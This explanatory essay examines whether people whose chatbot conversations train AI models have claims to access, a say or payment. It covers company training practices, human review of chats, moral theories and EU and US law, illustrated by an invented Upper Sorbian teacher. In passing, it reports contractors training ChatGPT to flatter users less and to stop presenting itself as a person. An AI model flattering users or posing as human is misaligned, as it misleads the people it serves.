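# Claims of Users on AI Models Improved by Their Conversations

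## How conversations become training data, and what users could claim

Most companies that offer AI chatbots to the public use their customers' conversations to improve their models. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect chats for training. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most of the major chatbots do this by default. Much of the public argument about the practice concerns privacy. A separate question is whether people whose conversations improved a model gain a legitimate claim to use it, to have a say in how the company runs it, or to share in what it earns.

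Interaction data consists of the prompts people give an AI system, its replies, their corrections and ratings, and records of what they accept or reject. A contributor is a person whose interaction data a company has used to train or adjust a model. Hundreds of millions of people may be contributors, and most have probably never thought about it.

Hanka, an invented user, teaches in Bautzen, in eastern Germany, and speaks Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language that few people outside the region know. She drafts worksheets and letters on a free chatbot account, but the model's Upper Sorbian is poor. It uses the plural for two people, where the language has a separate dual form, and it fills gaps with Czech. For a year she corrects it by typing out the right sentence, giving a thumbs-down or, often, just asking again. Then the company releases a new model that gets the dual right, and she has no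 way of knowing whether her corrections contributed.

### From a chat to a change in the model

The company first stores the exchange, usually along with other data. In 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced that it would train on data from its coding assistant and gave an unusually full list of that data. The list includes the suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Some of this is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a company interprets as approval or disapproval. A programmer who keeps a suggested line and Hanka, when she rephrases her question, haven't rated the answer, but the record still shows what they thought of it.

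The company next leaves out conversations from users who have refused training and tries to remove identifying details from the rest. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers, and blurs faces in uploaded images. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive material. These steps protect Hanka, but they also make it harder to show later which corrections were hers if she ever asks for payment.

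People read some of the conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later answers.

A conversation can then enter training in two forms. It can supply an example, which pairs a prompt with a good answer for the model to imitate. Hanka's corrected sentence or a reviewer's rewrite could serve as that answer. It can also supply a reward signal, a score that ranks one answer above another, so that training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Ratings suit this second use. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what the company's models can learn from, and adds that the models can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from chats. Companies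 give outsiders little detail about this step. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the process in a few sentences.

The last step is training. OpenAI divides model development into data preparation, pre-training and post-training, with further evaluation and improvement after release. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts, and this is where examples and reward signals from conversations are most obviously useful. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. If Hanka's sentences reach this point, they remain mainly as small changes spread across the weights, mixed with changes that came from everyone else. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of its suggestions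 after it trained on Microsoft employees' interaction data, though how much a model gains this way has to be measured by experiment.

### The people who read the chats

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology news site 404 Media. Cox had seen leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels, the rating system and some real prompts. A contractor reads the user's prompts, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's replies. The material shows contractors training the model to flatter less and stop presenting itself as a person.

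The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked before, which in some cases includes where that person may live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, and the company acknowledges that this filter makes mistakes. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the matter private.

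Cox quoted none of the prompts, to protect sources, so readers have to trust the description of them. The work clearly exists, since OpenAI explained its safeguards and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Its scale is harder to judge, although a few hundred people can read only a tiny fraction of what more than 900 million users write. Cox also says that repeated human rating is an overlooked reason these models improve, alongside scraped text and the engineers' skill. Some of the credit for a better answer therefore belongs to the worker who rated the old one, as well as to the user who prompted it.

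When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review of their chats, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. A year earlier, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that OpenAI's policies did mention human review, but they needed six separate OpenAI documents to piece together what the company does with chats.

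### What the companies permit themselves

King and Klyman's team at Stanford University audited 28 documents from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers took each main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to collect the policies shown to new users at sign-up. They coded the passages by hand, mostly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each coder's work.

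King and colleagues found that all six companies "appeared" to train on consumer chats by default. The qualifier was necessary because Amazon's written policies didn't address the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of Amazon's Nova, and because Google and Meta wrote only that they *could* use chats for training. The researchers took such wording to mean that a company does train on chats unless it expressly rules this out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about what went into any particular model.

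The companies differed widely in how long they stored chats. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and for three years if reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had refused training and for five years otherwise. The audit's summary table lists four companies as offering a way to opt out, although its text describes Google's route as unclear. Even after chats are deleted, a developer may continue to benefit from them through models already trained on them.

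A privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to do. Two companies could publish the same policy even if one trained on nearly every chat and the other on one in ten thousand. The audit therefore shows that Hanka's corrections were probably available for training, but it cannot show that anyone used them.

### Defaults in late 2026

Policies also change. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Under the new terms, which took effect on 8 October 2025 after a short delay, the company may use chats and coding sessions "if you choose to allow us to" (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*), and it keeps that data for five years. King and colleagues classify this change as a switch to training by default with an opt-out. The two descriptions are compatible if permission is already switched on when users are asked to choose, which would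 matter because most people leave default settings unchanged.

Opting out does not keep every conversation out of training. Under OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* contains a similar rule for rated replies. Hanka's thumbs-downs could therefore have allowed her chats to be used for training even with the setting off. Opting out at OpenAI or Microsoft also applies only to future conversations.

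| Company and product | Training on personal accounts | Setting that stops it | What the company may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | "Improve the model for everyone" | Rated conversations; sessions in special-access programmes for sensitive work |
| Anthropic, Claude | With the user's permission, in Anthropic's wording; on by default, in the Stanford audit's | "Model Improvement" | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
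| Google, Gemini | On unless the user turns it off | "Keep activity" | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data |
| Microsoft, Copilot | On for most signed-in adults | "Training on conversation activity", with a separate switch for voice | Chats for general product improvement, advertising and safety |
| GitHub, Copilot for code | On since 24 April 2026 | An opt-out under "Privacy" | No exception listed |

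Whether a company trains on users' conversations, and whether they can opt out, can also depend on where they live. Microsoft does not train on data from Copilot users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, though it offers the product in some of those places. Meta announced in 2025 that it would train on Europeans' public posts and conversations with Meta AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that users could opt out. Half a year earlier, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) had found no such option outside Europe and Brazil. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* describes the training data for Amazon's models as "licensed, open-source, proprietary, and publicly-available", which may or may not include customers' chats.

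OpenAI does not train by default on conversations from its business, enterprise and education plans, or on what developers send through its programming interface. Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub likewise exclude their business products from these consumer arrangements. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system. It also shows that these companies can sell a chatbot without learning from the buyer's conversations, and that they will promise this to customers who would presumably go elsewhere otherwise, which is leverage Hanka does not have on her own.

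### Users, web authors and paid annotators

Conversations are one of several sources of training data. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) lists public data, mostly from web crawls and standard datasets; non-public data from partners; and human feedback from AI trainers, employees and users. The people who produce this data have different relationships with the company. Those who wrote the scraped web pages were writing for other readers, and most never dealt with an AI developer. Annotators, the contractors and crowd workers who write and rate answers, are paid and follow instructions. Users accept terms of service and get to use a product, and the data they leave behind is mostly a by-product of using it for their own purposes.

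Hanka doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Much of what she did in her year of corrections was an annotator's work, but she wasn't paid for it. Icelandic, another small language, instead came to OpenAI through a partnership with Iceland's government, which could discuss terms with the company in a way that no single speaker can. A single training example may also combine Hanka's prompt, the model's answers, and a contractor's judgment of those answers.

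### What Hanka could ask for

If her corrections did help, Hanka might make an access claim, a claim to use the resulting model or to keep using it. She would have reason to if the company withdrew the model or charged a subscription she could not afford. In its modest form, the claim could be met by giving her an account. ChatGPT and its main rivals are hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, so the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw access. She could go much further and claim a copy of the model's weights. With those and suitable hardware, she or a Sorbian institute could run the model themselves, and the company could not switch it off. Some developers already publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are public.

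A voice claim is a claim to take part in decisions about the model. Hanka might want a say in which spelling the model treats as standard, or in when the company may retire it.

A benefit claim is a claim to a share of the money or other value that the model produces. Companies already offer contributors a better product in return, but people who contributed nothing get it too. OpenAI tells users that sharing their chats makes ChatGPT better for them and for everyone else, and GitHub thanks those who take part while promising the same features to those who refuse.

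A reason that supports one of these claims often doesn't support another. If Hanka's case rests on the work she put in, a payment might settle it, though she would still have no vote and perhaps no access to the model. If it rests on her dependence on the model for her lessons, that is a reason for continued access, and it would be just as strong if she had never corrected a word. A Sorbian speaker who has never used a chatbot may have as strong a reason as Hanka to want a say in how the model writes the language.

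## Moral arguments for and against a claim based on contribution

Suppose that Hanka's corrections did improve the new model's Upper Sorbian. Whether the company then owes her anything depends on a moral principle that connects helping to make a thing with having a claim on it. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several such principles, which differ a good deal in what she would be owed if she contributed anything at all. Measuring the size of her contribution would require experiments.

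Much of the debate uses the slogan "democratising AI", which blurs the claims. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four separate goals behind the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading its profits, and giving more people a part in governing it. Wider use, shared profits and shared governance correspond roughly to the access, benefit and voice claims. These goals can conflict. A company that spends its surplus on free accounts for teachers has less left to pay contributors, and contributors with a vote might well prefer to be paid.

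### Labour and desert

John Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can come to own part of the natural world by working on it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns their own labour.
2. A person who works on something that nobody owns mixes that labour with it.
3. So the thing becomes theirs, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

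Locke's examples were gathered acorns and ploughed fields. A chatbot is different because engineers, annotators and investors had put work and money into it before Hanka used it. A person who weeds a neighbour's field does not come to own it. She might answer that the company's own title is doubtful, since it built the model largely from other people's writing. That is a fair objection to the company's claim, but it doesn't make her the model's owner.

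Robert Nozick raised a further difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea mixes the two, but loses the juice and does not gain the sea. Hanka's sentences mixed with the weights in much the same way. Locke also believed that labour creates most of a thing's value, and this helps her more, because she could ask for only the value she added. But that is a benefit claim, which gives her no vote and no copy of the weights.

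Most modern defenders of paying users rely on desert, the idea that useful work merits a reward, which does not require Locke's theory of property. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that companies should pay the people whose data makes their software valuable. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018) and compared data work with housework, which societies long relied on without counting it as work. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that treating data as free ignores what users do to create it and distributes the gains unequally. The programme is now called "data dignity". According to *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), it seeks recognition and decent working conditions as well as pay, and it covers content that companies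 use to train large AI models.

The argument is that useful work deserves a reward, that users' conversations are useful work, and that companies therefore owe users a reward. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues separately argue that people have little reason to produce good data if nobody pays for it. This argument is about incentives rather than desert, so it gives the company a reason to pay for next year's corrections but not for those Hanka provided last year.

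The obvious objection is that people who chat with a model are using it, not working. Someone who asks for a soup recipe wants to make soup. Hanka is unusual because she typed out the right sentence to correct the model, and even she mostly wanted a usable worksheet. Defenders of the claim can reply that a person's motive doesn't settle what counts as work, since many people enjoy their jobs and a lot of hard work is unpaid. That seems right, but it shows only that some chatting could be work, not that asking for a recipe is.

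A deeper problem is that the value of data doesn't depend on the effort put into it. Hanka might spend an hour explaining the dual in a message that the company's privacy filter then discards. Her neighbour might notice a dangerous error in a medicine dose, spend two seconds clicking thumbs-down, and change how the model answers thousands of people. Hanka deserves more if desert depends on effort, but her neighbour deserves more if it depends on results. Results also depend on what other users have done. The tenth person to make a correction may add a lot and the ten-thousandth almost nothing, although both did the same thing.

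Hanka has a stronger argument if she points to the contractors whom companies pay to improve answers. If she and a contractor write the same corrected sentence, and the company trains on both, it is hard to see why only the contractor deserves money. The company can reply that the contractor did assigned tasks for a promised wage, while Hanka made no such agreement. That explains why the company owes the contractor that wage, but it doesn't show that her sentence was worth less. The company also can't easily call her correction an unrequested favour, since it provided the thumbs-down button and invited her to use it.

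Desert gives some support to a benefit claim by people who deliberately teach a model something, and much less to one by ordinary users. It doesn't support a voice claim unless one also thinks that workers should govern the firms they work for, which is a respectable view but needs its own argument. Access could serve as payment in kind, though the company would then be free to pay money instead.

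Defenders of data as labour can also make their case without appealing to effort. Labour law protects workers largely because a worker usually needs the job more than the employer needs that worker. Users are in a similar position, since one person can stop using a chatbot without the company noticing, while the company can rewrite the terms for everyone. On this reading, the comparison with labour is about bargaining power, and the natural remedy is for users to organise, perhaps in data unions. The argument does not settle whether the existing terms are unfair.

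### Fair exchange

A company could accept all this and say that it has already compensated Hanka. She got a year of worksheets from a product that is expensive to run, on terms she accepted. When two parties freely make an exchange that benefits both, neither owes the other more than they agreed to, just as a cider maker who buys a farmer's apples doesn't owe the farmer a share of the cider.

This argument is good where its premises hold, but it is not clear that an exchange took place. GitHub promises the same features to programmers who refuse to let their data be used for training as to those who allow it, so programmers don't have to provide data to get the features. The data looks more like a donation to a museum that has free entry, even if the museum depends on donations.

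That weakens the company's defence but doesn't help Hanka much, because donors don't usually get a share of the museum. But donors do know that they are donating. Salvaggio (2024), writing mainly about artists in *Context, Consent, and Control*, describes current data collection as mandatory rather than participatory. He argues that companies which rely on opt-outs have an incentive to design them badly. If users find Meta's form so confusing that they give up before the deadline, Meta gets their data. OpenAI spreads its terms across several documents, so a teacher who signed up for help with worksheets is very unlikely to have considered what she was giving in return.

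If users didn't properly consent to the use of their chats, that supports a demand that the company ask properly or remove the data. It doesn't directly support a demand for a share of the profits. But where the company can't undo the use because its model has already trained on the chats, compensation is the obvious substitute, so a complaint about consent can indirectly become a claim to a share of the benefits.

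Ordinary users, unlike business customers, also have no power to negotiate. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the large technology companies "data monopsonists", meaning buyers who face so little competition that they can set the price, which has been zero. But a take-it-or-leave-it offer isn't unfair for that reason alone. Bus passengers can't negotiate their fare, yet it seems fair if competition or a regulator keeps it near what the journey costs to provide. The complaint about bargaining power therefore needs some standard of a fair price.

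Paying subscribers, whose chats OpenAI also uses by default, can reply that they have already paid for the service in money, so the service cannot also be their payment for the data. OpenAI might say that subscriptions would cost more if nobody's chats improved the product. If so, subscribers who opt out should pay more than those who don't. At most, this argument supports a discount, and only for subscribers.

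What companies tell users about the purpose of training may also matter. If Hanka left the training setting on because the company told her she would get a better product, and it then puts the improved model behind a subscription she can't afford, she has lost the return it led her to expect. This gives her a modest claim to continued access for a reasonable time, on terms like those she had when she contributed. The claim doesn't extend to the model's weights, which nobody led her to expect. Salvaggio suggests that people may be more willing to share their data with models that are open to all, and contributors could make openness a condition in advance, though Hanka did not.

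### Exploitation

An exchange can be voluntary, leave both sides better off, and still be unfair. Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (2020, first published in 1996) concentrates on such cases. The usual illustration is a motorist stuck in a snowstorm and a tow-truck driver who demands ten times the normal fee. The motorist agrees and is better off paying than freezing, but the driver has taken unfair advantage. Wertheimer measures the unfairness by comparing the fee with the price a competitive market would have produced.

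The argument has three premises when applied to chatbots. First, a company exploits people if it uses a defect in the market to pay them less than they would get under competition. Second, the market for conversations is defective because a few companies write the terms and most users don't understand them. Third, contributors get less for their conversations than a competitive market would pay. If all three are true, companies exploit contributors and owe them the difference.

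One objection to the argument is the non-worseness claim. The company had no duty to offer Hanka a free chatbot, and on this claim, if leaving her without one would not have been wrong, offering her one on terms that leave her better off cannot be wrong either. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, contrasts this with the view that an employment relationship can be exploitative even when the employer owed the worker nothing beforehand. The tow truck case suggests that the second view is right, at least if the driver was free to stay at home. But Richard argues that accepting it doesn't fully defeat the defence of such arrangements, which also relies on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation is a price out of line with a properly working market. A low wage may be the normal wage in such a market.

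The same difficulty affects conversations more severely. Suppose that 1,000 Upper Sorbian speakers use a chatbot, and that the model handles the language well as long as at least 900 of them allow training. Handling it well earns the company €50,000 a year. If Hanka alone withdraws, the company loses nothing, so a buyer in a competitive market would pay her nothing. The same is true of each of the other 999, so the individual prices add up to zero, although the company would lose the whole €50,000 if 101 of them left together.

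The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely wherever many people supply similar data. By Wertheimer's measure, the company has exploited nobody, because it pays each person the competitive price. Salvaggio objects to the reasoning that there is so much data in AI that nobody's data matters, and the Sorbian example shows that contributors' data can matter collectively even if no single person's does. To argue that they were exploited, contributors need a different standard for a fair price, such as what they could get by bargaining as a group. Even then, the argument would only support a claim to money. It doesn't address who should decide when the company retires a model.

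### Being affected

For decisions of that kind, many political philosophers look to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. According to Fung and Gray in *The All-Affected Principle*, the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he saw at once that it has strange implications. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should take part in US elections.

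Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would give a vote to everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He includes all possible decisions to avoid circularity, since whom a decision will affect depends on what is decided, which depends partly on who gets to decide. Almost everyone then has a stake in almost everything, so Goodin accepts that the ideal electorate is the whole world. He adds that including people whose interests aren't at stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. He concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is.

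If a company is deciding which Upper Sorbian spelling its model should treat as standard, Hanka has a say under the principle because she uses the language. Her aunt has the same say because, although she has never used a chatbot, she receives letters that the district office drafts with one. Contribution plays no part in the principle, so a contributor whom the decision could not affect, if there were one, would have no say.

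Goodin and Dahl applied the all-affected principle to governments, but many of the contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to firms and charities. Besides a vote, influence can mean a right to speak at a meeting, representation through a union, or a legal duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect people. It can also vary with the size of a person's stake, which Fung and Gray consider the more natural reading, though harder to put into practice. These weaker versions suit a chatbot better than a global election does. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries. A rule that gives everyone on Earth an equal vote on Sorbian spelling is plainly flawed. Influence in proportion to stakes would leave that decision mostly to Sorbian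 speakers.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argue that developers who shape people's lives without listening to them fail to treat them as equals, even when the results are good. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, they count it as domination when people have no part in determining the conditions of their own action. They also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Participants found the division fairer when they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Explaining the rules did not make it seem fairer.

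Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. They admit that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and seen that none was better. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt the procedure was fair, which doesn't show that they had a right to it. Their philosophical argument is stronger than the experiment, and it supports giving a voice to people whose lives a system shapes, whether or not their data went into it.

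### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, and that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks such participation has its own moral blind spots and is the wrong kind of answer to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already take collective decisions more democratic.

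The objection that participation has weak grounds matters most for contributors. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out Himmelreich's reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or people's involvement in a shared system of cooperation can justify it. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these, because a court's software is coercive only in that courts are, and the pervasive effects come from the surrounding society.

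Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it, and that this is a kind of coercion. They also deny that one can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, since developers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what "fair" means. The second point is convincing. The first uses "coercion" so broadly that the word would also cover electricity and roads. The word poorly describes Hanka's use of a chatbot, which she could stop tomorrow, but it fits better for her aunt, who can't refuse the district office's letters.

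They don't contest what Himmelreich says about cooperation, which may be a contributor's best basis for a voice claim. If Hanka and thousands of others help to make a model and also use it, they and the company are in something like a joint enterprise, and people in a joint enterprise can reasonably ask for a say in its rules. The argument is still narrow, because a person whose chats entered training through a default setting has cooperated only in a weak sense and may not know that the enterprise exists.

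The objection that participation is too demanding is harder to dismiss. Meetings take time, and people with secure jobs and free evenings have more of it. A users' assembly could easily leave decisions about Upper Sorbian to the few people who attend. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is demanding and propose involving representative groups instead of everyone. They also warn that companies can use consultation to make their existing plans look legitimate. In their view, participation empowers people only if it gives them decision-making power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. A thumbs-down button does not meet that standard. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but allow that democratising AI may well have drawbacks.

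How far Himmelreich's objections apply depends on why one wants participation. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons, which concern results, from reasons that hold whatever the results. If Hanka should have a say because she knows Upper Sorbian, the company could hire a linguist who knows it better, and her claim would disappear. If she should have a say because it is wrong for a company to impose its choices on a language community, a linguist could not take her place, but her claim would no longer depend on her year of corrections.

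### Data about other people

Arguments from work, price and consent treat the data as Hanka's, and the dispute as one between her and the company. In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that this misdescribes the problem. Some reformers want to give individuals control over their data and others want them to be paid for it. Viljoen thinks both miss the point of collecting data in a digital economy, which is to put people into relations with one another as members of a population. Information about one person is valuable to a company mainly because it applies to others.

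Suppose that Catholic and Protestant Sorbs tend to use different turns of phrase, and that Hanka and a few dozen others mention their parishes in chats. A model trained on those chats might then predict a stranger's religion from the wording of a job application. The stranger never used the chatbot or agreed to anything. Even if Hanka agreed and the company paid her well, that does not protect the stranger, and the payment may make things worse by encouraging her to reveal more.

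One argument for letting people decide together how companies may use their data is that data about one person reveals things about others who resemble them. A company's use of it can therefore help or harm people who never supplied any, while individual ownership settles matters only between the supplier and the company. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) calls the ties among the people whom data describes "horizontal relations" and proposes treating data as a "democratic medium".

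The theory works best where companies draw conclusions about people. A correction to a dual ending instead reveals a rule of grammar, which is unlikely to harm a stranger. Individual ownership seems odd even in this case, because Hanka learned the dual from her grandmother and from Sorbian books, and the model could use her correction only because other people speak the same way. If anyone deserves a return on the correction, the language community has at least as good a case as she does. The theory therefore supports a shared voice claim and perhaps a shared benefit, such as money for Sorbian schools, but it gives little support to a contributor who wants to be paid personally.

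### People who contributed nothing

The most difficult objection to basing claims on contribution is that it leaves people who contributed nothing with a weaker claim, other things being equal. Yet the people who most need a model, or who run the greatest risk from it, have often contributed nothing.

A boy in Hanka's class has severe dyslexia and can follow a history lesson only when the model simplifies the text and reads it aloud. His school account's chats are not used for training, so he has contributed nothing, but he has a much stronger reason than Hanka to keep his access. A translator in Bautzen has refused on principle to use a chatbot and is losing commissions to one. If the company has money to distribute in Bautzen, she may have a better claim to it than a teacher whose worksheets have improved.

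Who contributes is also partly a matter of chance. Someone in Brazil can use Copilot every day without contributing, because Microsoft doesn't train on chats from Brazil. A nurse who opts out to protect her patients contributes nothing. People whose language the model handles poorly have less reason to use it, and so fewer chances to improve it. A rule that rewarded contribution would penalise all of them and pressure people to give up their privacy to qualify.

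A defender can reply that a claim can have several good reasons behind it, and that the boy's need doesn't cancel Hanka's contribution. This is true, but how much it helps depends on what they are claiming. Access is easy to share because Hanka and the boy can both use the model, apart from the cost of running it. Money that goes to Hanka can't also go to the translator, though most societies manage a similar conflict by paying wages for work and taxing them to meet need. Votes are the hardest case because every extra vote for contributors makes the aunt's vote count for less, and it is hard to explain to her why a year of chatting should give her niece more say over the letters she receives.

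A better reply is that need alone doesn't show who owes the help. The boy's need is a reason for somebody to help him, but the duty may fall on his school or the state rather than on this company. Hanka's contribution, if she made one, went to a particular company that profited from it, so it identifies who would owe her. This reply doesn't work against the aunt or the translator, however, because the same company's product affects them.

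Contribution is therefore most convincing as a reason for a particular company to pay people who knowingly improved its model. It can also support continued access if the company led contributors to expect it, but users' need for the model is usually a stronger reason. It adds little to the claim to a say in decisions about the model, which rests almost entirely on being affected by them. The table shows how each argument applies to the three claims.

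| Argument | Access claim | Voice claim | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing labour (Locke) | Only if nobody already owned the model | No | At most the value a person added |
| Desert for useful work | Only as payment in kind | No, without a further case for workers' control | Some support for deliberate corrections, little for ordinary use |
| Fair exchange | Against anything beyond the agreed service | Against | Against, but weak for paying subscribers and where consent was poor |
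| What the company led users to expect | Continued use for a reasonable time | No | No |
| Exploitation (Wertheimer) | No | No | The shortfall from a competitive price, which may be nothing for one person |
| Being affected (Goodin) | No | Yes, for users and non-users alike | No |
| Equal standing (Wielinga and Buijsman) | No | Yes, for people whose lives the system shapes | No |
| Joint enterprise | Perhaps, for members | Some support, if people knew they were taking part | Some support |
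| Objections to broad participation (Himmelreich) | No bearing | Against broad participation, not against democratic oversight | No bearing |
| Relational theory (Viljoen) | No direct support | Yes, for the population that the data describes | Shared benefits, not individual payments |
| Need | Yes, whether or not the person contributed | No | Perhaps, though the state may be the one that owes it |

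## What the law gives people who help generate data

Hanka's legal position begins with the contract she accepted when she opened her account. OpenAI's terms of use are a fair example. Users keep whatever rights they have in their prompts and receive any rights the company has in the answers, and the company may use both to improve its services. Users may not use the answers to develop a competing model. Under those terms, the company could train a model on Hanka's sentences, but she couldn't give the model's answers to a Sorbian institute that wanted to train a rival. The terms don't entitle her to payment or a vote, and they don't guarantee that a model will stay available.

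European courts can strike out an unfair term in a consumer contract. If a court struck out the training licence, the company would lose its permission to train on Hanka's chats, but she would not automatically gain a share in the result. EU law on digital services also protects consumers who supply personal data instead of paying. If Hanka ends the contract because the service is faulty, the company must stop using the non-personal content she created. *ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (Cohen and Wendehorst, 2021) lists four exceptions to this duty. One, which fits a trained model rather well, covers content that the company has combined with other data and can't separate without disproportionate effort.

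Copyright adds little. It protects an author's own intellectual creation, so a story that Hanka wrote for her class would qualify, but a corrected dual ending probably wouldn't, because it is determined by grammar. Where she has copyright, the licence in the terms covers the company's use. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the same pattern on social media, where platforms obtain licences through standard consumer contracts. But an American judge allowed some artists who never signed such a contract to pursue a copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, for copying their pictures.

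### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Hanka some rights that a contract can't remove. She can ask for a copy of her personal data and move the data she supplied, in machine-readable form, to another provider. She can object to training if the company justifies it by its legitimate interests, and in some circumstances she can have her data erased. The company normally has a month to respond and can't usually charge her.

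Hanka could use a file of her year of chats to give another chatbot the same corrections. But these rights concern personal data, and they let her get a copy of it, stop its use or have it deleted. The rule that Upper Sorbian has a dual isn't personal data, even if the chat in which she explained it is. The GDPR also entitles people to compensation when a violation of it harms them, but a model that learned some grammar from Hanka has probably done her no harm. The GDPR has no rule for sharing a company's gains.

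The right to erasure comes closest to affecting the model itself. Models can reproduce some of the works they trained on. The *Texas Law Review* note acknowledges this, but its argument that deletion requests don't affect models, because models contain no copies of their training data, is too simple. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said more carefully that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Such an order would also take away the model that finally gets the dual right for Hanka.

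European law has stricter rules on telling people what happens to their data. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data must inform users, as Constantin noted in reporting on OpenAI's contractors. A company therefore can't rely on an outside firm to tell users that people read their chats.

### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers both personal and non-personal data. It gives the user of a connected product, such as a car or tractor, access to the data the product generates, and lets the user pass it to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user even to use non-personal data from the product.

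A chatbot in a web browser isn't a connected product, nor is it a service that such a product needs to work. The Act does cover voice assistants where they interact with connected products. If Hanka asked her car in Upper Sorbian to turn up the heating, she would probably have a right to the resulting data, but she has no such right when she corrects a worksheet. The Act also requires cloud providers to help customers move their data elsewhere, and some chatbot companies might count as cloud providers. Even then, she could take her own data but not the company's trade secrets, which would include the weights of a hosted model. The Act doesn't give drivers and farmers a share of the manufacturer's profits either.

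### The lawsuits of 2026

American users have sued, mostly over privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in mid-September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. When Law360 reported the case, no judge had decided whether the two could sue on behalf of other users. Cox had described the review work that same month, which makes the claim about outside reviewers plausible, but the users still have to show that OpenAI deceived them.

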